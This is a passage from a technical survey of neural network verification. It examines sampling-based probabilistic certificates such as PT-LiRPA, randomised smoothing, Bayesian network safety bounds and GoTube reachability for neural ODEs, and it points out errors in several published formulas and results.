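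Larger image classifiers can take far longer. Before the competition, the proposer of one benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six convolutional networks that certified training had made easier to verify. About 5% of the problems were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, and for one network the share was 14%.

The competition provides little evidence about pure sigmoid and tanh networks. Sigmoids appear in several benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN solved all 72 problems in one and all 194 in another, but those networks also contain ReLUs. DualApp wasn't among the 13 tools or in the SLiR experiments.

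DualApp's lead is therefore over the 2023 version of α,β-CROWN, and neither of these 2026 evaluations retested it. GenBaB has probably reduced the lead for users who can wait for the splitting to finish. DualApp might still be competitive when users have only a few seconds per image. ERAN's six-layer MNIST networks would be a natural test, since both the 2023 comparison and the SLiR paper used that architecture with sigmoid and tanh activations.

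## Sampling alone: certificates that hold with a stated probability

DualApp uses random inputs only to choose its lines, and checks every line against a proven outer range. Marzari and colleagues drop the check. Their method, PT-LiRPA (Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis), treats the range that random inputs reached as if it were the neuron's full range:

1. Draw n inputs uniformly from the perturbation region and run them through the network.
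2. Record the smallest and largest pre-activation of each hidden neuron.
3. Run an ordinary verifier such as CROWN or α-CROWN, with these sampled ranges in place of the outer ranges.

Shorter ranges allow closer lines, which tighten the bounds. But a neuron may take values outside its sampled range, where its lines can be wrong, so the certificate is only probabilistic.

Marzari and colleagues argue that a probabilistic answer is often more useful than a worst-case one. A worst-case verifier rejects a region whether it contains one bad input or many, and on large networks it may give no answer.

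### How many samples Wilks's formula requires

The sample size comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Suppose that the smallest sampled value should lie at or below the values that at least a share R of all random inputs produce. This is true as soon as one sample lands among the lowest 1 − R of the values. All n samples miss that group with probability Rⁿ, so the confidence ψ is 1 − Rⁿ, and the required number of samples is

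n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln R.

For 99% confidence and 99.9% coverage, this gives 4,603 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the size of the network or the distribution of the values, because it concerns only the fraction of inputs whose values fall within the range, regardless of how far outside it the remaining 0.1% lie. With hundreds of pixels, a range that holds the values for 99.9% of random inputs may span less than a tenth of the true range.

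The formula covers only one end of a range. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) state it correctly for a minimum or a maximum in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, but the PT-LiRPA paper applies it to both ends at once. Statistical tables from NIST, the US standards agency, list one-sided and two-sided limits separately. For a two-sided range, the confidence is

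1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ.

With 4,603 samples the confidence is only 94.4%, and reaching 99% takes about 6,640. The error is easy to fix, since 2,000 more runs take little time.

Covering a whole network takes far more samples. Marzari and colleagues require all m neurons to be right together, and their formula for the samples per neuron is

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

For 2,048 neurons, the formula requires 25 million samples per neuron, with a separate set for each. The paper's experiments used 350,000, and its algorithm shares one set among all the neurons. Even its worked example, with four hidden neurons, uses 10,000 samples where the formula requires about 24,000.

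The formula requires more inputs than necessary, though. A standard result from scenario optimisation, which studies constraints drawn at random, lets all the neurons share the same inputs. 350,000 inputs are then enough for 99% confidence that at least 98.8% of random inputs stay inside all 4,096 range ends.

### What the promise leaves out

This kind of certificate means that the bound holds for most random inputs. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and the inputs a classifier gets wrong can be extremely rare.

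Consider a ReLU neuron that receives

z = −1 + 0.01(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₇₈₄),

where each uᵢ is the change to one pixel, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Let the margin be 4 − ReLU(z). The true range of z is [−8.84, 6.84], so the margin falls to −2.84 at one corner of the box and the network is not robust. For random inputs, however, z has a standard deviation of only 0.16, and it exceeds zero about once in three billion draws. A sample of 350,000 inputs typically gives a range of about [−1.75, −0.25]. The neuron then looks permanently inactive, and PT-LiRPA without further correction certifies a margin of 4.

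PT-LiRPA first runs projected gradient descent to catch such cases, but this fails here too. The ReLU outputs zero at x₀ and at practically every random starting point, so the gradient of the margin is zero and the search never moves.

The certificate is still correct in Wilks's sense, because almost every random input has a margin of 4. A verifier could avoid this error by keeping the exact ranges in the first hidden layer, but PT-LiRPA samples that layer as well. The same error could also occur in later layers, where exact ranges aren't available.

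If a guarantee about random inputs is enough, the relaxation is unnecessary. When 4,603 random inputs all have a positive margin, we can conclude with 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of random inputs do. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues apply this test directly to the network's output. PT-LiRPA takes the minimum of its final linear bound over the entire box, so its certificates will often hold for many more inputs than Wilks's formula guarantees. However, claiming that they hold for all inputs requires a different argument.

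### A correction meant to cover every input

Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee from Wilks is weak, and they try to extend it to the whole perturbation region. They first assume a limit L on how fast the pre-activation can change, then calculate how likely a sample is to land close to the true minimum. They concede that the result can be too loose in high dimensions. For 784 inputs and a box with sides of length 1, they would need around 10⁶⁵³ samples just to guarantee an error below L.

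Their second attempt uses extreme value theory. The idea is that the spacing of the lowest samples indicates how much further down the true minimum lies. Sort the sampled values as Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Yₙ. The corrected lower end is

Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1),

where p is the permitted chance of error and a is an estimate of how quickly the values thin out near the minimum:

a ≈ ln ν / ln((Y_ν − Y₃) / (Y₃ − Y₂)), with ν = n^0.85.

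The upper end works the same way. If each end is right with probability 1 − p, then the ranges of all m neurons are right together with probability at least 1 − 2mp. The certificate would then hold for every input with that probability.

The printed exponent appears to be upside down. De Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, derives the interval from a limit law. Suppose that the share of random inputs within a distance t of the minimum shrinks like t^α. As n grows, the probability that the true minimum lies no more than x gaps below Y₁, where one gap is Y₂ − Y₁, approaches

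(x / (1 + x))^α.

Setting this equal to 1 − p gives x = 1 / ((1 − p)^(−1/α) − 1). The exponent here is −1/α, but PT-LiRPA's formula has −a, where a is an estimate of α, not of 1/α.

This makes the correction too small whenever α exceeds 1. For α = 2 and p = 0.01, the correct formula moves the end by 199 gaps, while the printed one moves it by 49. In the limit, the printed formula is right with probability (1 − p)^(α²), which is 96% here instead of 99%.

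### Why fixing the exponent isn't enough

The limit law describes samples that have come close to the minimum. For a pre-activation that is linear in the pixels of an MNIST image, α is 784. At p = 0.01, the correct formula would move the endpoint by 78,000 gaps, hundreds of times the true range.

In practice, the estimate a is far below 784 because random samples stay near the middle of the range. For a bell-shaped sample of 350,000 values, a is typically about 3. The correction then depends on the shape of the sample's tail, which provides almost no information about the corner.

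Marzari and colleagues identify a different obstacle, which is that their version of the theory assumes a differentiable network. For ReLU networks, they split each unstable neuron into its two states and, for each state, discard the samples that fall in the other. They report discarding less than 5% of samples on average. Each sample is discarded from one half of the split, so the two halves' discard rates add up to 100%, and the reported figure can only describe the half that holds most of the samples.

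The number of neurons causes the most serious problem. For 99% confidence over m = 2,048 neurons, 2mp must be at most 0.01, so p must be at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for each range end. The correction grows almost in proportion to 1/p. In the PT-LiRPA paper's test on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, PT-LiRPA gave tighter bounds than α-CROWN for 1 − p up to 0.995 and looser bounds above that. The required p is about 2,000 times smaller than the 0.005 at which PT-LiRPA lost its advantage, so the correction would be about 2,000 times larger.

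Marzari and colleagues nevertheless state that they used 1 − 2mp ≥ 0.99 when they measured certified radii on this network. This is hard to reconcile with a related experiment, in which they set p = 0.01 and describe the final results as at least 99% certain. With 2,048 neurons, that value of p makes 1 − 2mp about −40, which guarantees nothing. They probably used a similar value of p for the certified radii.

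The exact range of the single ReLU neuron above is [−8.84, 6.84], and the printed formula can give a range that is too narrow or far too wide, depending on p. With p = 0.01, the corrected range is typically about [−2.8, 0.8]. The certified margin drops from 4 to about 1.8, which is still positive and still false. With p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, the range would extend thousands of units in each direction.

### A network with two inputs

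Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method on a ReLU network with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3]:

- z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂
- z₃ = 4ReLU(z₁) − 2ReLU(z₂) and z₄ = 2ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)
- output = −2ReLU(z₃) + ReLU(z₄)

| Method | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−56, 32] |
| CROWN | [−42, 24.3] |
| CROWN with sampled ranges | [−34.4, 24.23] |
| CROWN with corrected sampled ranges | [−34.91, 24.3] |
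| Exact range | [−33, 18.89] |

(Working out the exact maximum by hand gives 18.86, at x₁ = 6/7 and x₂ = 3.)

The lower bound improves mainly because of z₃. Its true maximum is 22, and the largest value in the 10,000 samples was 21.9, but CROWN used an upper bound of 28 because this version computes all the hidden ranges with interval arithmetic. A verifier could tighten that bound without sampling. Backward bound propagation for z₃, with a slope of 0.29 in the lower line for ReLU(z₂), proves that z₃ is at most 24.5. This raises the output's lower bound from −42 to −37.8, which is more than half of the improvement from sampling, and the new bound holds for certain.

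Even here, the correction slightly underestimates some maxima, giving 6.99 for z₁ and 19.92 for z₄ when the true values are 7 and 20. The final bounds are still valid because the straight lines are loose enough to cover these small errors. When Marzari and colleagues apply the correction directly to the output, where no lines add slack, they get [−34.02, 18.83], which they acknowledge misses the true maximum.

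### Larger networks

On the MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, an exact solver could still compute the range of each of the ten outputs for one perturbed image. The preprint by Marzari and colleagues lists them next to the bounds from α-CROWN and from α-CROWN with PT-LiRPA. These are four of the ten, including the highest score (output 2) and its strongest rival (output 8), with the average length over all ten:

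| Output | Exact | α-CROWN with PT-LiRPA | α-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−17.26, −15.49] | [−17.44, −15.38] | [−17.77, −15.20] |
| 2 | [36.94, 39.06] | [36.66, 39.33] | [36.38, 39.45] |
| 4 | [3.39, 5.95] | [3.26, 6.10] | [3.12, 6.56] |
| 8 | [12.11, 14.34] | [11.98, 14.59] | [11.72, 14.82] |
| Average length | 2.28 | 2.66 | 3.18 |

α-CROWN overestimates the ranges by 39% in total and PT-LiRPA by 16%. All ten PT-LiRPA intervals contain the exact ones. This is the best evidence in the paper that sampled ranges can work in practice despite the gaps in the theory, though it comes from a single image.

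Marzari and colleagues compared the certified radii from PT-LiRPA with those from CROWN and from an earlier probabilistic method, *PROVEN* (2018). PROVEN keeps the proven outer ranges and the sound lines, and becomes probabilistic only in the last step. CROWN minimises its final linear function over the whole box, whereas PROVEN bounds how low that function goes for all but a small share of random perturbations, such as 0.01%. If 784 pixels change independently and have equal weights, Hoeffding's inequality limits the drop to about 15% of the worst case. PROVEN's guarantee too holds only for random perturbations, although Marzari and colleagues describe it as holding for every input in the region.

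| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0087 |

The largest gain over PROVEN is 3.31 times, on the CIFAR-10 network in the last row, and the smallest is 0.4%, on the first network. Each radius is an average over ten images. The PROVEN figures come from its paper because its code was unavailable. Against newer worst-case verifiers, including α-CROWN and β-CROWN, the gains on three MNIST networks ranged from 1.40 to 1.86 times.

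A larger radius is an improvement only if it is correct. Sampled ranges that are far too short also produce larger radii, and these results don't show whether that happened. Comparing the radii with exact ones on the smallest network would have helped check.

### Running times and competition problems

Marzari and colleagues call the extra running time negligible. For the smallest MNIST network, they report 0.001 seconds per set of 350,000 samples and 0.27 seconds for all 253 sets. But one set requires about 650 billion multiplications, which would take about 0.03 seconds at the peak single-precision speed of their graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000. At that speed, 253 sets would take at least 8 seconds.

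Total certification time on that network rose by 11.7 seconds, from 35.7 to 47.4. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network it rose by 56 seconds, and the same calculation gives at least 50 seconds for sampling. Marzari and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger radii, but sampling probably accounts for most of it. Their timer may have stopped before the graphics card finished, a common mistake because graphics cards work in the background.

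They also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Problems | Undecided by α,β-CROWN | Undecided with PT-LiRPA | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s → 16 s |
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s → 92 s |
| CIFAR bias field | 16 | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s → 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s → 426 s |

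PT-LiRPA declared all eight undecided problems safe, but whether they are is unknown because the sound verifier ran out of time on them. On the other 165 problems, the two versions reported the same numbers of safe and unsafe cases. This is reassuring, but 147 of those problems have 16 inputs or fewer, where random samples can come much closer to the true ends. The six new answers on TinyImageNet, where each problem has 9,408 inputs, most need an independent check.

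Much of the time saved on TinyImageNet comes from avoiding timeouts. If the six undecided problems each ran for the full 200 seconds, the sound verifier needed only about 230 seconds for the other 18. The saving on the bias field benchmark is more convincing. Excluding two 300-second timeouts, α,β-CROWN took about 950 seconds for 70 problems, while the version with PT-LiRPA took 409 seconds for all 72.

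### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids neuron ranges altogether, and its certificates cover adversarial inputs. It does this by certifying a different classifier. Given a network f, the smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the label that f assigns most often. Let p_A be the probability of that label. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, give the standard result, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019. If p_A is above ½, then g returns the same label for every input within the radius

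R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The proof considers the worst-case network consistent with p_A. Moving the input by a distance r moves its noisy copies by the same distance. The label's probability falls the most if a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement separates the label from all the others. The probability is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as r is less than R. No network with the same p_A can give a lower probability, so the certificate doesn't depend on the architecture. For example, with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32.

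Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it:

1. Run f on n noisy copies of the input and count the votes for the leading label.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A, which exceeds the true value with a probability of at most, say, 0.001.
3. Put this lower bound into the formula for R.

The stated probability applies only to step 2. If the lower bound is correct, the certificate holds for every input within the radius, including rare or adversarial ones. But with a certificate based on Wilks's formula, some inputs may violate the bound even when the sampling succeeds.

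The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all n noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), which gives these maximum radii:

| Samples | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Increasing σ raises the limit, but more noise also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p_A.

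Sampling takes most of the certification time. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet image and needed about 110 seconds for each image on one graphics card. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours on such a card.

### Getting by with fewer samples

Using fewer samples shortens the certified radius by an amount that depends on the image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates this reduction by replacing the Clopper–Pearson bound with a normal approximation. If p_A is 0.9, the approximation gives a typical radius of 1.27σ with 100,000 samples and 1.13σ with 1,000, so using 99% fewer samples shortens the radius by only 11%. If the noisy copies always get the same label, the same cut in samples shortens the radius by 35%, from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. Large samples are therefore most useful for the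 images that the network classifies most reliably.

A verifier can also get more out of the same samples. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) develops tighter confidence intervals and reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the usual radius with one that also uses the probability of the second most common label, p_B:

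R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This version can certify an input even if no label gets half the votes. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the usual formula gives none.

Other methods stop sampling once the radius has settled, or use fewer samples on easy images. Park and colleagues remove the sampling at the time of use by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single pass. Since its predictions can be too high, they compare them with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of images. They choose a safety margin δ large enough for nearly all of those images and certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ), where q is the surrogate's predicted share for the leading label.

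Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing with a fixed number of samples. One surrogate pass replaced up to 10,000 noisy passes, and after about 100,000 images the method had saved as much computation as its training used.

The surrogate's guarantee is weaker, though. Ordinary smoothing draws fresh noise for each image, so its error probability applies to every image separately, including one an attacker has chosen. The surrogate's error probability is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the comparison set. If the user allows a 1% error probability, the certificates for some kinds of image could be wrong much more often, and an attacker could look for those images.

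### Why the radii are not comparable

A smoothing radius applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. f could misclassify an isolated point right next to the input without changing the vote, because noisy copies of the input would almost never land on that point. Anyone relying on the certificate must therefore also predict with g, which normally takes many runs of f per image.

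The regions also differ. A box in which each of d pixels may change by up to ε has corners at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from its center. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a smoothing radius must be 28 times as large as ε to cover the box. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius is 0.95, which covers a box with ε = 0.034. The same radius also covers changing only one pixel by 0.95, which is far outside the box.

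Marzari and colleagues report that PT-LiRPA certified radii up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomised smoothing. The largest ratio was on the four-layer sigmoid network, where PT-LiRPA certified 0.0551 and smoothing 0.0244. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, smoothing had the larger radius, 0.0063 compared with 0.0047. They don't say whether they converted the smoothing radii from Euclidean distance to box size. If they didn't, the 0.0244 covers a box with ε of only 0.0009, and the correct ratio for boxes would be 63. They also used networks that others had already trained, apparently without added noise, which tends to make votes on noisy images less consistent.

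## The same choice in Bayesian networks and neural differential equations

The networks discussed so far have fixed weights and a fixed number of layers. Bayesian neural networks have random weights, and neural differential equations replace the layers with a process that runs continuously in time. Verifying either kind also requires choosing between random sampling and gradients. The search is over weights for Bayesian networks and over starting states for neural differential equations.

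### The probability that a random network is safe

Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. These distributions are usually normal and independent. Drawing a value for every weight gives an ordinary network, and how much the predictions for an image differ between draws indicates how uncertain the model is.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask for the probability P_safe that a network drawn in this way gives a safe output for every input in the perturbation region. Only the weights are random, so a single bad input makes a drawn network unsafe. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had estimated a similar probability statistically. Wicker and colleagues instead prove a lower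 bound on P_safe:

1. Draw a value for every weight.
2. Build a box around these values in which each weight may vary by λ standard deviations in either direction.
3. Run bound propagation with intervals for the weights as well as the inputs. Each term of a pre-activation is now a product of two uncertain numbers, whose extremes lie at the ends of their intervals.
4. Keep the box if the bounds prove every network in it safe. Otherwise discard it.
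5. Repeat, and add up the probabilities of the boxes kept, counting overlaps only once.

A box's probability is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls in its interval. The boxes kept contain only safe networks, so their total probability can't exceed P_safe. As with DualApp's random inputs, an unlucky draw can loosen the bound but can't make it false.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, added upper bounds and certificates for the average prediction over all draws. They proved that a traffic-sign network with 471,000 parameters gives the correct label an average probability of at least 0.81 on every image within ε = 2/255 of one speed-limit sign.

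### Three ways to find safe boxes

A large box often fails the proof, while a small one contains almost no probability. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore compare the fixed boxes with two searches that adjust the size:

- **Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE)** tries λ, 2λ, 3λ and so on around each draw, and keeps the last box that passes.
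- **Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE)** first computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. It then extends the box further, by a factor of 1 + ρ, in the direction that raises the margin. Where the gradient is zero, it extends both sides.

A network that Batten and colleagues use as an illustration is small enough to work through. It computes ReLU(w₂·ReLU(w₁)), both weights have a standard normal distribution, and an output of at most 1 is safe. The network is unsafe only if both weights are positive and their product exceeds 1, so P_safe is about 95%. Suppose the draw is w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, with λ = 0.25 and ρ = 1:

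| Search | Interval for each weight | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | [0.25, 0.75] | 3.1% |
| PIE | [0, 1] | 11.7% |
| GIE | [−0.5, 1] | 28.4% |

PIE and GIE both stop when the next box would reach above 1. But lowering either weight lowers the output here, so GIE extends the box twice as fast downwards and covers more than twice as much probability as PIE. Both methods need three rounds of bound propagation, while the fixed box needs one.

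For the same draws, PIE never certifies less than the fixed boxes, because its first box is the fixed one. Batten and colleagues state the same result for GIE, but the proof doesn't apply, because GIE's first box is larger and may fail where the fixed one passes. This happens in the small network for the draw w₁ = −0.5, w₂ = 0.5 with λ = 1 and ρ = 1. The fixed box is safe, but both gradients are zero, so GIE doubles the box in every direction and certifies nothing. Starting with a small λ makes this failure unlikely.

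### Results for an equal number of calls

Batten and colleagues gave each search the same number of bound-propagation calls per image and tuned the size of the fixed boxes by grid search. The table shows the average certified probability in percent. The network names give the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons in each.

| Network | ε | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
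| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2 × 150 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

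GIE came first or tied for first on every network. But most of the improvement came from enlarging the boxes, which added 11.6 percentage points on average. The gradient added another 2.6. It helped most on the CIFAR-10 network, but ε was zero there, so those certificates cover only the unaltered image.

Individual images can differ greatly from these averages. On one CIFAR-10 image, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.2 raised the certified probability from 36.5% to 97.8%. On many others, the gradient could make little difference. For the network with one layer of 256 neurons, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a certified probability above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

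The number of weights explains much of this all-or-nothing pattern. The 1 × 512 network has 407,050 weights and biases. A box centred on their means that extends four standard deviations each way has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹², because at least one weight or bias almost always falls outside it. At five standard deviations, the probability is 79%. A million of the smaller boxes would together cover less than 0.001% of the probability, so enlarging one box is far more useful than drawing many. This fits PIE's results on the MNIST networks, where it needed eight enlargements before its bound became meaningful and at most 13 to reach its best value.

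### Why the gradient is cheap here

Computing the gradients raised the total runtime by 3.3% on the 1 × 128 network and by 0.2% on the 2 × 1024 network. The appendix labels these figures as PIE's, but only GIE uses gradients. Saving one bound-propagation call in 30 would offset the 3.3% increase.

GIE gets the directions for all the weights from one backward pass and reuses them each time it enlarges the box, while DualApp needs a separate gradient for each hidden neuron. On the four-layer MNIST network, estimating inner ranges by sampling took over 90% of DualApp's runtime, whereas in the Bayesian case bound propagation takes nearly all the runtime.

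If the user accepts a probabilistic certificate, a verifier can sample whole networks, verify each one with its weights fixed, and count how many pass. Batten and colleagues did this with 50 draws and found that, for most networks, the estimates were higher than the certified bounds. If all 50 draws pass, a Clopper–Pearson bound puts P_safe at 87% or more with 99.9% confidence, regardless of how many weights the network has.

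### An error in the earlier code

Batten and colleagues also found that the code released with the 2020 paper overestimates the certified probability. The correct calculation multiplies the interval probabilities within each box and then adds the products. The code instead combines each weight's intervals from all the boxes, then multiplies across weights.

If two weights have independent standard normal distributions and the verifier has proved two boxes safe, one with both weights between 0 and 1 and the other with both between 1 and 2, the boxes' total probability is 13.5%. The code would merge the intervals into [0, 2] for each weight and report 22.8%, which includes two squares the verifier hasn't checked. The method is sound, but the probabilities published in 2020 are not valid lower bounds. The table above uses corrected code.

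### Neural differential equations

In a neural differential equation, a network f computes how fast the state x changes, so that dx/dt = f(x), and a numerical solver computes the state over time. Such equations can describe a robot together with its neural controller. Verification bounds where the state can be at each time if it starts anywhere in a ball of radius δ₀ around a given state x₀. These bounds form a tube that encloses all the trajectories.

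Deterministic tools usually push an enclosing set forward in small steps. Each step adds some excess volume, which the next step carries along, much as loose outer ranges grow from layer to layer. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, avoid this build-up with Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), which returns to the initial ball for every time t. It looks for the starting state x whose trajectory is furthest from the central one at that time. Call this distance d(x). The maximum always lies on the ball's surface, so SLR searches only there:

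1. Draw a random point on the surface.
2. If an earlier cap (see step 4) already covers the point, record its distance and skip the search. Otherwise, follow the gradient to a local maximum of d. (The paper minimises −d, so it calls this gradient descent.)
3. Let D be the largest distance found so far.
4. Around each visited point x, draw a cap of radius (μD − d(x))/λ, where λ is a proven limit on how fast d can change. No starting state in the cap can end up further away than μD.
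5. Stop when the probability that the caps cover the furthest starting state reaches 1 − γ. The tube's radius at time t is then μD.

With γ = 0.01 and μ = 1.1, the tube holds with 99% confidence and its radius is at most 10% too large. (The last line of the printed algorithm returns D, but the text uses μD.) Using the gradient reduces the number of samples needed, because finding a larger D enlarges all the caps.

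Interval arithmetic proves the limit λ, so the only random part is whether the caps cover the furthest point. If they do, the bound holds for every starting state, unlike one based on Wilks's formula.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. If every cap has half the radius of the initial ball, the paper's formula gives 28 samples for 99% confidence in two dimensions and about 2.4 million in 16 dimensions. The paper contains no experiments.

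### GoTube drops the descent but keeps the derivatives

In *GoTube*, Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) implemented SLR and found it far too slow, even for a simple model of a car. They attributed this to the interval arithmetic, the gradient descent and following many starting states. Each descent step has to solve the differential equation again up to time t, and can't begin until the previous step has finished. Random points are independent, so a graphics processor can follow large batches at once. GoTube therefore replaces the descent with more random points.

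It still computes a derivative at each point, the factor λₓ by which the equation stretches small differences between starting states. It also estimates from the samples how quickly this factor can change, Δλ, and obtains the radius r of each cap from

λₓr + Δλr² = μD − d(x).

The derivatives determine how much of the surface each point covers, but they no longer move any points. This is faster than interval arithmetic but weakens the guarantee, because the caps now hold only with a stated probability. For 99% confidence overall, GoTube requires about 99.5% confidence in the caps and 99.5% in the coverage.

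Gruenbacher and colleagues compared GoTube at 99% confidence and μ = 1.1 with four deterministic tools. The table gives the average tube volume. Only the last two systems contain neural networks.

| System | Best deterministic tool | GoTube |
|---|---|---|
| Brusselator | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Robot arm | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Dubins car | 0.045 | 0.026 |
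| Cardiac cell | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Cart-pole, liquid time-constant network | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Cart-pole, continuous-time recurrent network | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ |

The factor in the last row is more than three million, but volumes exaggerate differences in high dimensions. For example, in ten dimensions this factor would correspond to a radius about 4.5 times as large.

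GoTube's advantage is clearest over long periods. On the Dubins car, the other tools' tubes exploded at around 20 seconds of simulated time, while GoTube continued to 40 seconds, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computation. On the two cart-pole systems, only GoTube reached 10 seconds. Tighter tubes take much longer to compute. As μ decreased on one system, the volume shrank by a factor of about 400 and the runtime rose to around 400 minutes. SLR has no comparable figures because Gruenbacher and colleagues couldn't get it to finish on their high-dimensional systems.

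An outside comparison was less favourable. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, tested GoTube against their own deterministic tool, NNVODE, and against JuliaReach, a deterministic tool that the GoTube paper hadn't included. These are some of the runtimes:

| System | Simulated time | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
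|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | 106 s | 59 s | 47 s |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | 140 s | 28 s | 7.5 s |
| Cart-pole | 1 s | 1,591 s | 14 s | 404 s |
| Cart-pole | 2 s | 3,066 s | 36 s | 835 s |

GoTube was the slowest of the three on every nonlinear system and usually produced the largest sets. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per tool and list no graphics processor, which GoTube relies on for speed. Even so, JuliaReach was 86 times as fast as GoTube on the longer cart-pole problem and gave a deterministic guarantee. Accepting a statistical guarantee therefore doesn't always save time, at least in simulations of a few seconds.

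### Tubes as a training signal

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses GoTube to decide when an expert should take over from a controller that is still learning. It first computes a tube around the states that the expert visits. The expert takes over when the state gets too close to the edge of the tube or leaves it, and returns control to the learner once it has brought the state far enough inside.

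Computing a tube took between ten minutes and three hours, compared with up to 15 minutes for a training run, but each task needs only one tube. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, control switched 84 times on average before the learner could do the task alone, compared with 536 times for LazyDAgger, which trains a separate model to predict when the learner needs help. Lemmel and colleagues say the learner's performance stayed the same, but its reward on half-cheetah was about 10% lower than with LazyDAgger.

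The thresholds mattered a great deal in their tests, although they also say that their method doesn't need thresholds tuned for each task. In one version of the half-cheetah experiment, the learner's reward was 7,338 when the expert took over at 80% of the tube's radius and handed back control at 50%. The reward was −340 with thresholds of 100% and 90%.

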